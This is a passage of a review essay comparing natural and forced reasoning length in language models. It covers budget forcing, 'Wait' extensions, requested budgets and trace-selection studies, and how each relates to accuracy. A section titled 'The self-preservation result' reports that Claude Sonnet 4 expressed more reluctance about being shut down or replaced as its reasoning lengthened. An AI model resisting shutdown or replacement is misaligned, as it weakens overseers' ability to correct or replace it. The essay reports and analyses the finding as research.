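The figure for reconsideration is surprising in the other direction. At the rate Kou and colleagues measured for this model, a trace of 8,000 tokens should contain "wait" about 26 times. Yet 91 of the 312 long traces apparently contained neither "wait" nor any of the other phrases. Perhaps the team counted a phrase only when the model was reconsidering a complete answer. That would be a more useful measure but would require more than the simple phrase matching they describe.

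If the 12% gap means percentage points, the traces with reconsideration phrases were about 45% accurate and the others about 57%. The gap is roughly twice its standard error, so it could be real, but it doesn't show that reconsidering lowered accuracy either. Models may reconsider more often on hard questions, and longer traces have more places for the phrases to appear.

### After publication

The July version repeats the April version's table of natural lengths and the conclusion based on it. Neither the code nor the traces appear to be public, and there appears to be no correction.

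Other researchers have mostly used the study without retesting it. In July 2026, Lee and colleagues cited it for the idea that self-doubt comes before negative flips, and based their count of hedging phrases on that idea.

The November 2026 paper by Zhou, Rong and Lin, a different team despite the shared surname, comes closest to a reply. They cite the study as reporting that accuracy falls at long budgets, and argue that such curves largely reflect which traces are still running. Their objection applies to the natural column of the check, where each row contains different questions. It doesn't apply to the main forced curves if, as the method implies, every budget covers the same questions. Forcing could still distort those curves, a possibility the natural traces were supposed to rule out.

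The team could remove much of the uncertainty by releasing one line of data for each natural trace, with the question, length, final answer and any earlier answers used to count flips. Other researchers could also repeat this half of the experiment, since the model and the 560 questions are public.

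## Studies that measured natural and forced length on the same tasks

Zhou and colleagues found that natural and forced traces of similar length were almost equally accurate. Three studies from 2025 had already tested natural and forced length on the same tasks, and they often found that the two were related to accuracy in opposite ways.

### Short by luck or short by force

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing in *s1* and also tested rejection sampling, which leaves the model's traces unaltered. They sampled responses to each question until one fit under a length limit and discarded the rest, so every trace they kept had ended naturally. They ran s1-32B this way on the thirty AIME 2024 problems, with limits of 3,500, 4,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Each problem supplies one trace at every limit, so hard problems aren't overrepresented at the higher limits.

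The team scored each method by its average slope,

scaling = (1 / number of pairs) × Σ (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a),

where f(a) is the accuracy of a run that used a thinking tokens, and the sum covers every pair of runs with b greater than a. Budget forcing scored +15 and rejection sampling −35. The team also tried stating a limit in the prompt, with and without budget forcing to enforce it, and simply telling the model to think briefly or at length.

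| Method | Slope | Best accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | +15 | 56.7% | 5 |
| Rejection sampling | −35 | 40.0% | 5 |
| Token limit stated in the prompt | −24 | 40.0% | 5 |
| Token limit stated and enforced | +13 | 40.0% | 5 |
| Told to think briefly or at length | +25 | 36.7% | 2 |

Much of the difference between +15 and −35 probably comes from short lengths. s1-32B rarely finishes an AIME problem in under 3,500 tokens. Rejection sampling took 655 tries on average to get one trace that short and 97 to get one under 4,000, but only one or two at the loosest limit. A cap of 3,500 tokens would cut off most of the model's traces partway, whereas rejection sampling keeps only the rare trace that finishes early.

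Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that in these rare traces the model was on the right track from the start, while in longer ones it made mistakes and backtracked. They looked at one problem that the model solved with a limit of 4,000 tokens but got wrong with a limit of 8,000. The model went straight to the right approach in the short trace and backtracked a lot in the long one.

If they are right, we should expect the two slopes to be opposite. As the limit loosens, both methods approach the model's ordinary behaviour, the cap from below and rejection sampling from above. The cap's curve can therefore rise and rejection sampling's curve fall even if long reasoning does no harm.

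The prompts with a stated limit show the effect of forcing more directly. The stated limit alone gave a slope of −24, and s1-32B stayed within it in only two of the five runs. When the team enforced the same kind of limit with budget forcing, the slope became +13, although the best score didn't change. With thirty problems, chance could have contributed, but the change in slope is what we would expect if cutting traces off lowered accuracy at the tight limits.

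The two main methods also used different sampling temperatures. Budget forcing ran at temperature 0, while rejection sampling ran at temperature 1 because it needs randomness to avoid repeating the same trace. Without forcing, s1-32B solved fifteen of the thirty problems at temperature 0. Rejection sampling solved at most twelve, even at the loosest limit, where it discards few traces or none. The higher temperature may therefore have reduced the score by about three problems, regardless of length, so we can compare the directions of the two curves but not their heights.

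We also can't compare the sizes of the slopes, which are presumably in percentage points per 1,000 tokens. Accuracy that starts at 40% or less can't fall by 35 points per 1,000 tokens all the way from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens, so that figure must come from runs with similar average lengths. When two runs differ by only 200 tokens, getting one more problem right or wrong changes the slope between them by almost 17 points per 1,000 tokens.

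These slopes provide little information about extensions, which matter most for the dispute over long reasoning. Adding "Wait" twice raised s1-32B's score on AIME from 50.0% to 53.3%, a gain of one problem. The inserted text seems to matter, though. On MATH-500, the model scored 93.0% both without extensions and after two with "Wait", but 90.2%, a net loss of fourteen problems, when the team suppressed the end-of-thinking marker twice without adding text.

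### Forty extensions

A month later, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *Thinking Out Loud*, ran a much longer test of the extension in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*. They used QwQ-32B-Preview, three distilled R1 models and LIMO, another open reasoning model, all at temperature 0.7 with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

To study natural length, they sampled five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest, as Su and colleagues later did with ten. The longest were about twice as long as the shortest. Accuracy did not rise consistently with length for any model, and it sometimes fell, especially on AIME and on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. When a model gave both right and wrong responses to a question, the right ones were shorter on average, for every model and on all four benchmarks.

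To test forced length, the team used ninety AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. They deleted the final answer from a response, added either "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model gave the higher probability, and let the model continue. They repeated this forty times, which made the responses roughly three times as long. Choosing the more likely word keeps the added text a little closer to what the model would have written itself than always adding "Wait".

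R1-Distill-32B, R1-Distill-14B and LIMO became more accurate over the early extensions, then oscillated, with no further gains after about ten extensions. QwQ-32B-Preview and R1-Distill-1.5B steadily lost accuracy.

The paper shows the natural results only as charts, but a separate experiment gives numbers. To test a voting method, the team drew two responses per question and compared taking the shorter one with taking a majority vote. A vote between two responses can't settle a disagreement, so its accuracy should be about the average of the two. That gives

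accuracy of the longer ≈ 2 × (accuracy of the vote) − (accuracy of the shorter).

For R1-Distill-32B, the vote scored 59.8% and the shorter response 62.2%, so the longer response must have scored about 57.3%. The next table gives the same calculation for all five models.

| Model | Longer minus shorter natural response (points) | Effect of forced extensions |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | −4.9 | Rose, then oscillated |
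| R1-Distill-14B | −3.1 | Rose, then oscillated |
| LIMO | −8.4 | Rose, then oscillated |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | −7.1 | Fell steadily |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | +3.1 | Fell steadily |

Only R1-Distill-1.5B moves in the same direction in both columns. Gaps this small on ninety problems could be chance for any one model, and QwQ's gap doesn't fit easily with the finding that its correct responses were shorter than its incorrect ones. But I see no sign here that a model's natural results predict how extensions will affect it.

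The team investigated the conflict for R1-Distill-32B and R1-Distill-14B. They took the shortest and longest of the five responses to each question and extended the two groups separately. The short responses improved a good deal, and the long ones much less.

This allows a rough comparison at equal length. Forty extensions roughly tripled the length of the responses, so after perhaps twenty, the initially short responses would have been as long as the longest natural responses to the same questions. The short responses had probably started out more accurate and had since improved, so the forced traces were probably more accurate than natural ones of the same length. If so, forced traces can make long reasoning look better than it is when the model reaches that length by itself.

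The counts of changed answers help explain why the models differ under forcing. Corrections were rare everywhere, at under 10%. R1-Distill-32B kept an initial wrong answer 72% of the time, compared with 32% for QwQ. Since QwQ rarely corrected its wrong answers, at least half of them must have changed to different wrong answers.

Changing an AIME answer at random almost never makes it correct, so QwQ's decline may only reflect a tendency to change its answer when prompted. R1-Distill-32B's net gain is less likely to be due to chance, and suggests that the extensions led it to correct real mistakes.

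### Asking for length

Gema and colleagues compared natural length with requested budgets on nine models. In their prompts, they specified a number of thinking tokens, added a phrase such as "think harder", and wrote in capital letters that the model must use all of the tokens. For OpenAI's models, they set effort to low, medium or high instead. Except at a budget of zero, this is not forced decoding, because the model still decides where to stop. For the zero budget, they gave open models an empty thinking block, in effect a cap at the first token.

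Comparing requested and natural length in this study can therefore show whether length a model is told to produce has the same effect as length it reaches by itself, but not how "Wait" affects a trace.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives another example of models following such requests loosely. On grade-school arithmetic, Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked to reason for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024, so quadrupling the request lengthened the reasoning by 70%. Gema and colleagues plot accuracy against the tokens actually used, which avoids mislabelling the lengths, but a flat curve can still mean that the lengths hardly varied.

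The most striking difference comes from a trivial counting task. A prompt mentions, say, an apple and an orange, adds up to five irrelevant mathematical statements, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70% of the time in the shortest of its five natural responses and 30% in the longest. There were 500 such questions, so chance can't explain a gap of 40 points. Under requested budgets, R1 showed no such fall. (The team ran a compressed, 4-bit version of the model.)

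Other models behaved differently on the same task:

- Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both tests.
- Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B became less accurate with natural length but more accurate with requested length. Their gain came from the step between no reasoning and a little reasoning, after which accuracy levelled off. The natural responses have no zero-length group to match that step.
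- o3-mini stayed close to 100% throughout.

When the distractors were pieces of Python code, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% under requested budgets, a larger drop than with natural length.

In the team's 200 logic puzzles, the model works out who has which property from a list of clues. All nine models became less accurate as their natural responses got longer. As the requested budget increased, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini improved, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and recovered, and several other models showed no clear trend. For R1, the paper reports a pronounced decline in the main text but a flat or noisy result in the appendix. Its descriptions of o3 also conflict.

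Some of the natural decline on these puzzles could come from the token limit. The models had a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens, and the team estimates that the largest puzzle needs about 6,400 if the model never backtracks. A trace with a lot of backtracking could still reach the limit.

Predicting students' grades gave the opposite result. The models saw details such as hours of study and sleep, without example students, and estimated a grade from 0 to 10. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 made larger errors as requested budgets grew. With natural length, most trends were flat or noisy. Only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse, and R1 seemed to improve. When the prompt included graded examples, most of the declines disappeared.

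So long reasoning looked less harmful on the puzzles when its length was requested than when it was natural, but more harmful on the grades. No single correction would convert one kind of result into the other.

The wording of the request also matters. In a third test, the team gave the models a token budget but told them they didn't have to use all of it. On the puzzles, o3-mini had done better with larger budgets when told to use every token. When it could use fewer, it did worse as the budget grew, as it had when its natural reasoning was longer.

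### The self-preservation result

The study's finding most obviously relevant to safety is about Claude Sonnet 4. Gema and colleagues asked it 953 questions about being shut down or replaced, such as how it feels about a plan to unplug it in favour of a better assistant. As reasoning got longer, the share of answers that expressed no wish to survive fell from 60% to 47%, a drop too large to be chance with that many questions.

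The team reports this result only for requested budgets. In the distractor tasks, models fixated on irrelevant details with or without instructions to think longer, so the instructions weren't the cause. The team gives no such comparison for the shutdown questions. Sonnet 4 may express more reluctance whenever it reasons for longer, or it may do so because it was instructed to keep examining its feelings until it had used 16,000 tokens. Under the same kind of instruction, o3's result moved slightly the other way, from 72% to 76%, and R1's hardly changed.

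Testing whether longer answers to a question show more reluctance would require only sampling each question repeatedly under an ordinary prompt and sorting the answers by length. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) collected thirty answers per question from Sonnet 4 and other models on the same family of safety questions, but they analysed how inconsistent the answers were, not how reluctance varied with length.

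### Where the directions agree

The table below lists cases from the three 2025 studies in which the direction is reasonably clear for at least one kind of length. "Set length" means budget forcing in the AIME rows and a requested budget in the others.

| Model | Task | As set length grew | As natural length grew | Same direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | AIME | Rose | Fell | No |
| R1-Distill-32B, R1-Distill-14B, LIMO | AIME | Rose, then oscillated | Fell slightly | No |
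| R1-Distill-1.5B | AIME | Fell | Fell | Yes |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME | Fell | Unclear | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 4 | Counting, maths distractors | Fell | Fell | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | Counting, maths distractors | No clear trend | Fell | No |
| Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | Counting, maths distractors | Rose, then levelled off | Fell | No |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini | Logic puzzles | Rose | Fell | No |
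| Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini | Grades, no examples | Fell | Fell | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | Grades, no examples | Fell | Rose or noisy | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Shutdown questions | Fell | Not reported | Unknown |

In most of the disagreements here, natural length looks worse than set length. This is the opposite of the worry about budget forcing, which was that it makes long reasoning look worse than it is. If "Wait" were the main cause of the reported harm, we would expect set length to look worse.

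This doesn't show that natural length causes more errors. A model may write a long trace because its reasoning has already gone wrong, whereas software or a prompt lengthens traces whether or not that has happened.

### Later work

Hägele and colleagues provide the closest follow-up, although their models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family) date from 2025. They collected at least thirty responses to each GPQA question and split them at the question's median length. The longer and shorter halves were about equally accurate, but accuracy rose with larger requested budgets. Natural and requested length again had different effects on the same questions.

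They also measured how consistent the models' errors were. They divide error into bias, a steady pull towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, the scatter between responses. Then

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

This measure is 0 when a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 when its errors come entirely from variation between attempts. It was much higher in the longer half of natural responses than in the shorter half. Larger requested budgets lowered it slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

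Ghosal and colleagues measured scatter only on extended traces. Errors are also more scattered in long natural traces, so the interruptions may not be the only cause of the scatter in the extended ones. But the natural traces showed no clear loss of accuracy, so more scatter doesn't have to mean more wrong answers.

*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) tested caps by comparing forced and unforced runs of six small open models on an auction task. The model sees several possible bids with their chances of winning and must pick the one with the highest expected profit. A score of 0% means reasoning gained the model nothing, and 100% means it did as well as an exact calculator. When forced to reason for exactly 768 tokens, the models scored between 42% and 85%. Five of them also ran with a limit of 4,096 tokens, stopped by themselves, and scored between 91%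 and 100%.

Four of the five models typically needed about 1,000 to 1,400 tokens, so the forced budget had cut them short. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the weakest under forcing, scored poorly mainly because the team had asked for its answer without first inserting the end-of-thinking marker. When they inserted the marker, its score on the same 768 tokens of reasoning doubled from 42% to 84%. The budget forcing procedure that Muennighoff and colleagues describe does insert the marker, but small departures from it are common.

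### Models from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on a model released in 2026. Some recent experiments cover parts of it.

*Budget Internalization* extended the traces of a version of Qwen3.5-4B that the researchers had trained further with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per response. That training had shortened the model's natural responses on AIME from 27,000 tokens to about 5,000. The researchers deleted the model's final answer and added "Wait" up to four times, which produced about 2,600 to 2,700 extra tokens. With an overall limit of 64,000 tokens, accuracy didn't change on AIME and rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench.

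With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the same extensions lowered accuracy by 36.1 points on AIME and 51.0 on GPQA Diamond. Presumably the model lost a finished answer and ran out of tokens before giving another. If the team had tested only this tighter limit, the drop could be mistaken for evidence that extra thinking harmed the model's reasoning. The team compared the extended traces with the model's ordinary ones, not with natural traces of the same length, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a model that reached that length unaided would do better.

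*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna on decisions that arise partway through long tasks. Both models made the most errors on questions that depend on work much later in the task, and at every setting with reasoning switched on, they also reasoned longest on those questions. Yet raising the requested effort from lowest to highest changed accuracy by only −0.2 points for Sol and +2.2 for Luna. With about 1,000 responses per setting, either change could be due to chance. The effort results suggest that question difficulty explains most of the pattern in the natural lengths, which on their own, pooled over all the questions, would make long reasoning look harmful to both models.

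*Brief Is Better* (2026), a study of models that choose which software function to call, used a different kind of check. Accuracy collapsed at large reasoning budgets, and the researchers asked whether they had pushed the models past their natural stopping point. They counted how often each model tried to stop before its budget ran out. Neither of the two models tried to stop early on any of the 200 tasks at any budget.

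They conclude that the decline is real and not a product of their method. The count does rule out forced extension as a cause, because the model never tried to end its reasoning. But it also means that the software cut off every trace at a cap, so the experiment had no natural traces for comparison.

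## Why longer natural traces are more often wrong

Wrong answers tend to come from longer traces even without budget forcing. *U-Space* (2026) pooled traces from three models on four benchmarks. The median incorrect trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark.

How much accuracy falls in longer traces depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's MATH-500 responses into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 scored 93.3% in its best group and 44.4% in the longest, and R1-Distill-7B fell from 91.1% to 24.4%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking still scored 84.4% in its longest group, a few points below its peak. All these percentages are multiples of 1/45, so each group probably holds about 45 responses, too few to conclude much from a difference of a few points.

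Longer natural traces could be wrong more often for three reasons. The first is selection by difficulty, where hard questions lead to both longer traces and more wrong answers. The second is that a wrong turn, such as trying a method that doesn't work, both lengthens the trace and leads to a wrong answer. The third is that length itself may cause errors, because a model that was heading for the right answer keeps reasoning until it reaches a wrong one.

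Of the three explanations, only harm from length itself is overthinking in the strict sense, and stopping the model sooner would fix only that problem. If the model has taken a wrong turn or the question is too hard, stopping earlier mostly produces the wrong answer sooner. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have compared increasingly similar traces.

### Several traces for one question

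Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled twenty responses to each question from four reasoning models. They scored the shortest response to each question, the longest, and one picked at random. All three scores cover the same questions, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the results. Truncation can't explain them either, because the team left out traces that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens.

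The table gives average accuracy on ninety problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT, another student mathematics competition.

| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

For Nemotron, an Nvidia model, the shortest traces beat the longest by 34.5 points, with 57 problems solved compared with 26. Across these benchmarks and GPQA Diamond, the team reports that taking the longest trace instead of a random one loses 5.4 to 18.8 points, although its own figures for DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics show a loss of 19.3.

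Differences in difficulty between questions therefore can't fully explain the fall here, as they did in the earlier example of easy and hard questions. Zeng and colleagues and the s1 team had found a trend in the same direction in smaller samples. But difficulty still matters. When Hassid and colleagues split the mathematics problems into thirds by success rate, Nemotron averaged 5,700 tokens on the easiest third and 16,600 on the hardest.

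Wrong turns could produce a table like this one even if length itself does no harm. Suppose 30% of a model's traces for some question take a wrong turn, which doubles their length and cuts their accuracy from 90% to 40%. A random trace is then right 75% of the time. The shortest of twenty traces will almost always be one without a wrong turn, with 90% accuracy, and the longest will almost always be one with a wrong turn, with 40%. Compared with picking a random trace, picking the longest lowers accuracy by 35 points, while picking the shortest raises it by only 15.

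Three of the four models show this lopsided pattern, losing 12 to 19 points with the longest trace and gaining only 2 to 5 with the shortest. However, we would also expect this pattern from a model whose reasoning gets worse only beyond a certain length.

The contents of the traces fit the idea of wrong turns better. In mathematics, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's correct traces averaged 95 words and phrases such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", while its incorrect ones averaged 352. Longer traces have more room for such words, so Hassid and colleagues also compared traces of similar length. Correct traces still had fewer of them in every case except DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics. Lee and colleagues found that incorrect traces also contain more repeated calculations than correct ones of similar length, and somewhat more self-contradiction.

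An early error doesn't always lengthen a trace, though. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) checked which answer the first step of each trace led to. A wrong first step made a wrong final answer more likely, but the model wrote roughly as much after it as after a correct one. Perhaps the model often failed to detect the error and so made no long attempt to correct it.

### Which questions show the effect

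In September 2026, He and colleagues examined which kinds of question length matters for. They sampled 64 responses to each GSM8K and MATH-500 question from three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On partly solvable questions, which a model answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked around the average length of the correct traces and fell on either side, as described earlier. On easier questions, accuracy dropped only slightly for the longest traces, and on harder ones it was low at every length.

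Part of this pattern is arithmetic, so it doesn't by itself show that models overthink mainly on questions at the edge of their ability. Depending on the model and benchmark, the model answered 72% to 94% of the easy questions correctly all 64 times. On those questions, length can't separate right answers from wrong ones because there are no wrong ones. Length, or any other factor, can make the most difference on questions that the model solves half the time.

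The same arithmetic may explain a result in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), which sorted the responses to each MATH question into five bins by length. Shorter responses were clearly more accurate only at level 5, the hardest, where models make the most mistakes.

There were also few partly solvable questions. Subtracting the easy and hard ones from the totals leaves between 20 and 39 for the two larger models on each benchmark, and 36 and 82 for the smallest. With 64 responses per question, the curve is smooth, but its shape could still depend on a handful of unusual questions.

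Unusually short traces also have low accuracy, which would not happen if length only did harm. Some of them presumably stop too soon and skip a step that the question needs.

He and colleagues then trained the smallest model with a reward that subtracted points for length. Its traces became shorter, and its accuracy rose on some of the partly solvable questions. The researchers suggest that the longer responses contained unnecessary steps that overrode correct reasoning. But the reward also gave points for correct answers, so the model may simply have become better at the problems.

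### Abandoned steps

Feng and colleagues tested whether length stands in for something more specific. They used ten models on GPQA Diamond and on 300 mathematics competition problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each trace into a graph of its steps and marked the steps on branches that the model had tried and given up. From this the team calculated

failed-step fraction = abandoned steps / all steps.

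A trace with forty steps, ten of them abandoned, scores 0.25. "Failed" means only that the model abandoned the branch, and the steps on it may have been correct. A trace with no abandoned steps scores zero, even if its final answer is wrong. Because the measure is a fraction, a trace doesn't score higher just for being long.

Among traces for the same question, longer ones were less accurate for most of the models. Traces with a higher fraction of failed steps were less accurate for all ten models on both sets of questions, and this link was stronger than the one between length and accuracy. How early the first failed step came made little or no difference.

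To test whether the fraction could help select a trace, the team sampled 64 traces per problem and kept the one with the lowest fraction. On AIME 2025, this beat random selection by roughly 5 to 13 points. Keeping the shortest trace generally helped less, and it didn't help for GPT-OSS-120B.

Feng and colleagues chose among finished traces without changing any of them. Picking the trace with the fewest abandoned steps would work just as well if those steps were only a symptom of another problem, so this result doesn't establish causation, although they present it as causal evidence.

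Their second intervention does change the traces. They took 80 incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B and cut each off just after an abandoned branch. The model then continued eight times from each of three versions: with the branch left in, deleted, or replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the continuations reached the correct answer.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
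|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting a branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points, so a failed attempt seems to keep lowering accuracy after the model has abandoned it. This supports the second explanation and adds a mechanism to it.

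However, deleting a failed branch also shortens the text, and the summaries only partly separate these two effects. They describe what the model tried in far fewer words, and in three of the four rows they recover most of the gain. This suggests that knowing about the failure does little harm and that the damage comes from the full text of the attempt. We still can't tell whether the misleading details or the length of that text causes the damage. Deleting an equally long stretch of successful reasoning would have helped to distinguish these two causes.

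The team also edited only traces that had ended in a wrong answer, so the branches it selected were more likely than most to have done damage. In a trace that ends with the right answer, an abandoned branch may have helped by ruling out an approach that doesn't work.

### Short and long traces with the same plan

If wrong turns explain why long traces fail, long and short traces that take the same route should be equally accurate. Wang and Reid (2026) tested this on 25 models in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*. They sampled each model many times on the same question, then looked for two responses that followed the same reasoning plan, one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. The model wrote both traces without intervention.

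A language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, judged whether two traces shared a plan. It read them with the numbers masked, so it couldn't just compare their results. For GSM8K, software first checked that both traces performed the same kinds of operations in the same order of dependence. That check doesn't work on the more symbolic problems in MATH-500, the main benchmark, so the model decided alone there.

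The measure is the accuracy of the long traces minus that of the short ones. Pairs in which both traces are right, or both wrong, cancel out, which leaves

Δ = (pairs where only the long trace is right − pairs where only the short one is) / all pairs.

Only the mixed pairs can change Δ, so Wang and Reid had a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, check all the mixed pairs on MATH-500 and a sample of the rest, 6,065 pairs in total. The table gives their MATH-500 results with 95% intervals.

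| Models | Δ, first judge | Δ, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | +0.019 (0.010 to 0.027) | +0.032 (0.022 to 0.043) |
| Independently trained reasoning models | −0.005 (−0.010 to 0.000) | −0.007 (−0.012 to −0.001) |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.004 (−0.016 to 0.023) | −0.024 (−0.046 to −0.002) |

Before pairing, Qwen3-4B showed a correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy. The relationship nearly disappeared among its same-plan pairs. For the independently trained reasoning models as a group, Δ was −0.005, which means that the short trace alone was right in about five more pairs per thousand than the long trace alone. The intervals are consistent with a real loss of accuracy, but of at most about one percentage point.

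R1-Distill models did about two points better with longer traces. Models that other groups trained from the same base model, with the same teacher and recipe, showed no such gain, so Wang and Reid attribute the gain to peculiarities of the released R1-Distill models.

The gain is small, but it matters here because much of the research on forcing uses this family. Hassid and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored almost 18 points lower when they took its longest trace instead of a random one. But when the plan stayed the same, longer traces from R1-Distill models were, if anything, better. The two experiments used problems of different difficulty, and the longest of twenty traces is a more extreme choice than a trace 1.5 times as long as its partner. Still, we would expect this contrast if the longest traces fail because the model changed its plan.

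A language model labelled the additional material in each long trace without knowing which trace was right. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference to whether the long trace beat the short one, but checking did. In R1-Distill's pairs, the winning long traces were more likely to contain verification, or a test that put the answer back into the problem. Verification was also associated with winning in the independent reasoning models.

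The correlation's disappearance doesn't show that the plan was responsible, because the paired traces share both a question and a plan. If the original correlation was calculated across traces from different questions, holding the question fixed may have removed much of it. Comparing pairs that share a question, whether or not they share a plan, would show how much each contributes.

### What the pairing leaves out

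A more serious objection is that people who believe in overthinking usually claim that, rather than just expressing the same argument in more words, the model finishes the argument, doubts it, tries something else and ends up with a worse answer. Such a trace contains a change of plan, so the judge may well reject it as a partner for a short trace that stopped at the first answer.

This is like testing whether long drives get people lost by comparing only drivers who stayed on the same road. Some would take longer than others, but the comparison would exclude most of the drivers who got lost.

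The result is still partly informative despite this objection. The judge accepted traces in which the model checked its work, since the surplus tokens in the accepted pairs included checks, and these did no noticeable harm overall. But checks that led the model to abandon its approach would more often have changed the plan, and the dispute is about those cases.

The near-zero result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that extra tokens are harmful in themselves, but only weak evidence against the idea that models abandon correct answers as they keep reasoning. To test the second idea, we would need the accuracy difference among the pairs that the judge rejected. If long traces were much less accurate in those pairs, that would show that changing plan and failing go together, but not which causes the other. A model may change its plan because the first one had already failed.

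### Rewritten traces and filler

Wang and Reid used natural pairs because rewritten traces also have a problem. In a pilot, they tested 335 verbose rewrites with speculative decoding, in which one model proposes tokens and a second accepts or rejects them according to the probability it gives them. The second model rejected the first token of every rewrite, even when the rewrites came from the same model under a different prompt.

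They conclude that rewritten traces are foreign to the model, whatever their content. The test covers only opening words, and a text with an unusual first word could continue in a way the model might well have written. Still, the result is a reason for caution in any experiment that gives a model reasoning it didn't produce. Inserting a single "Wait" is a far smaller change, and Feng and colleagues' edited traces keep the model's own words except in the summaries, but the model still didn't write the join in such a trace.

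Researchers can test the effect of length more directly by supplying the text themselves. In a separate experiment on GSM8K, Wang and Reid gave six models a concise solution, either as it was or padded with fluent sentences that contained no reasoning. The padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points, and for four of the six models by about 2 points or less. When given a version of similar length that spelled out the reasoning, the models scored 2 to 25 points higher than with the padded one.

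So a small amount of irrelevant text does slight harm at most. But these solutions were about 120 words long, and the dispute over natural traces concerns traces a hundred times longer.

### Stopping one trace at different points

The most tightly controlled comparison uses a single trace and changes only where it ends. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for six models on AIME, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. It cuts each trace into steps of roughly 256 tokens and samples sixteen answers at the end of every step. On average, the complete trace was 9.03 points less accurate than the same trace at its best stopping point, and 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that point.

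These figures likely overstate the harm from length, even though they seem to hold everything else constant. The researchers chose each best point by looking at the results, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at all of thirty stopping points, with sixteen answers at each, the best point would score about 75% on average. The complete trace would then look 25 points worse, although the model's true accuracy never changed.

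Most real traces would show a smaller error, because the model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong at most points in the trace. But an appendix shows that the error exists. With only four answers per point in the trace, the average loss would have been 11.07 points. It falls to 9.87 with eight answers, 9.34 with twelve and 9.03 with sixteen, and would presumably keep falling with more.

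Another result from the study gives a more cautious estimate. The researchers chose one token limit for each question and applied it to all sixteen of its traces, instead of picking the best point for every trace. That choice rests on far more answers, so luck has less effect. With the best limits, average accuracy reached about 76%, compared with 72.3% for complete traces. This gain of under 4 points still depends on hindsight. Luck may not fully explain why it is smaller than the 9-point gain, since traces for the same question can need different stopping points.

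*Thinking Past the Answer* reports much larger gains from perfect stopping. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3's accuracy would rise from 55.8% to 77.9% if every trace ended at the first line where a forced answer was correct. But this counts a lucky guess at any line as a success, so with about 125 lines per trace and four options per question, random guessing would score nearly 100%.

The same study tried a stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. For models that reason about images, the researchers ended each trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps. This roughly halved the traces' length, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, which suggests that length was not the main cause of the models' errors.

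Forced answers complicate all of these comparisons, because a model may answer badly when interrupted. Kang and colleagues instead read the answers that the models stated themselves. They found that between 17% and 48% of the tokens, depending on the benchmark, came after the first stated answer. The final answer was slightly more accurate than the first, so on average the models corrected a few more answers than they spoiled by continuing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that longer reasoning is generally harmful, although a model might still have done better to stop on a minority of questions.

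## When agreement rules out an artefact, and how to design a stronger check

Hard questions and wrong turns can lower the accuracy of long natural traces even if length itself does no harm. A researcher who finds that natural and forced traces both decline may therefore be looking at two separate problems. Zhou and colleagues instead treat the shared decline as evidence that budget forcing was not to blame. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

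1. Forced traces become less accurate as they get longer.
2. Natural traces of the same length become less accurate to the same extent.
3. If forcing caused the decline in forced traces, natural traces would not show it.
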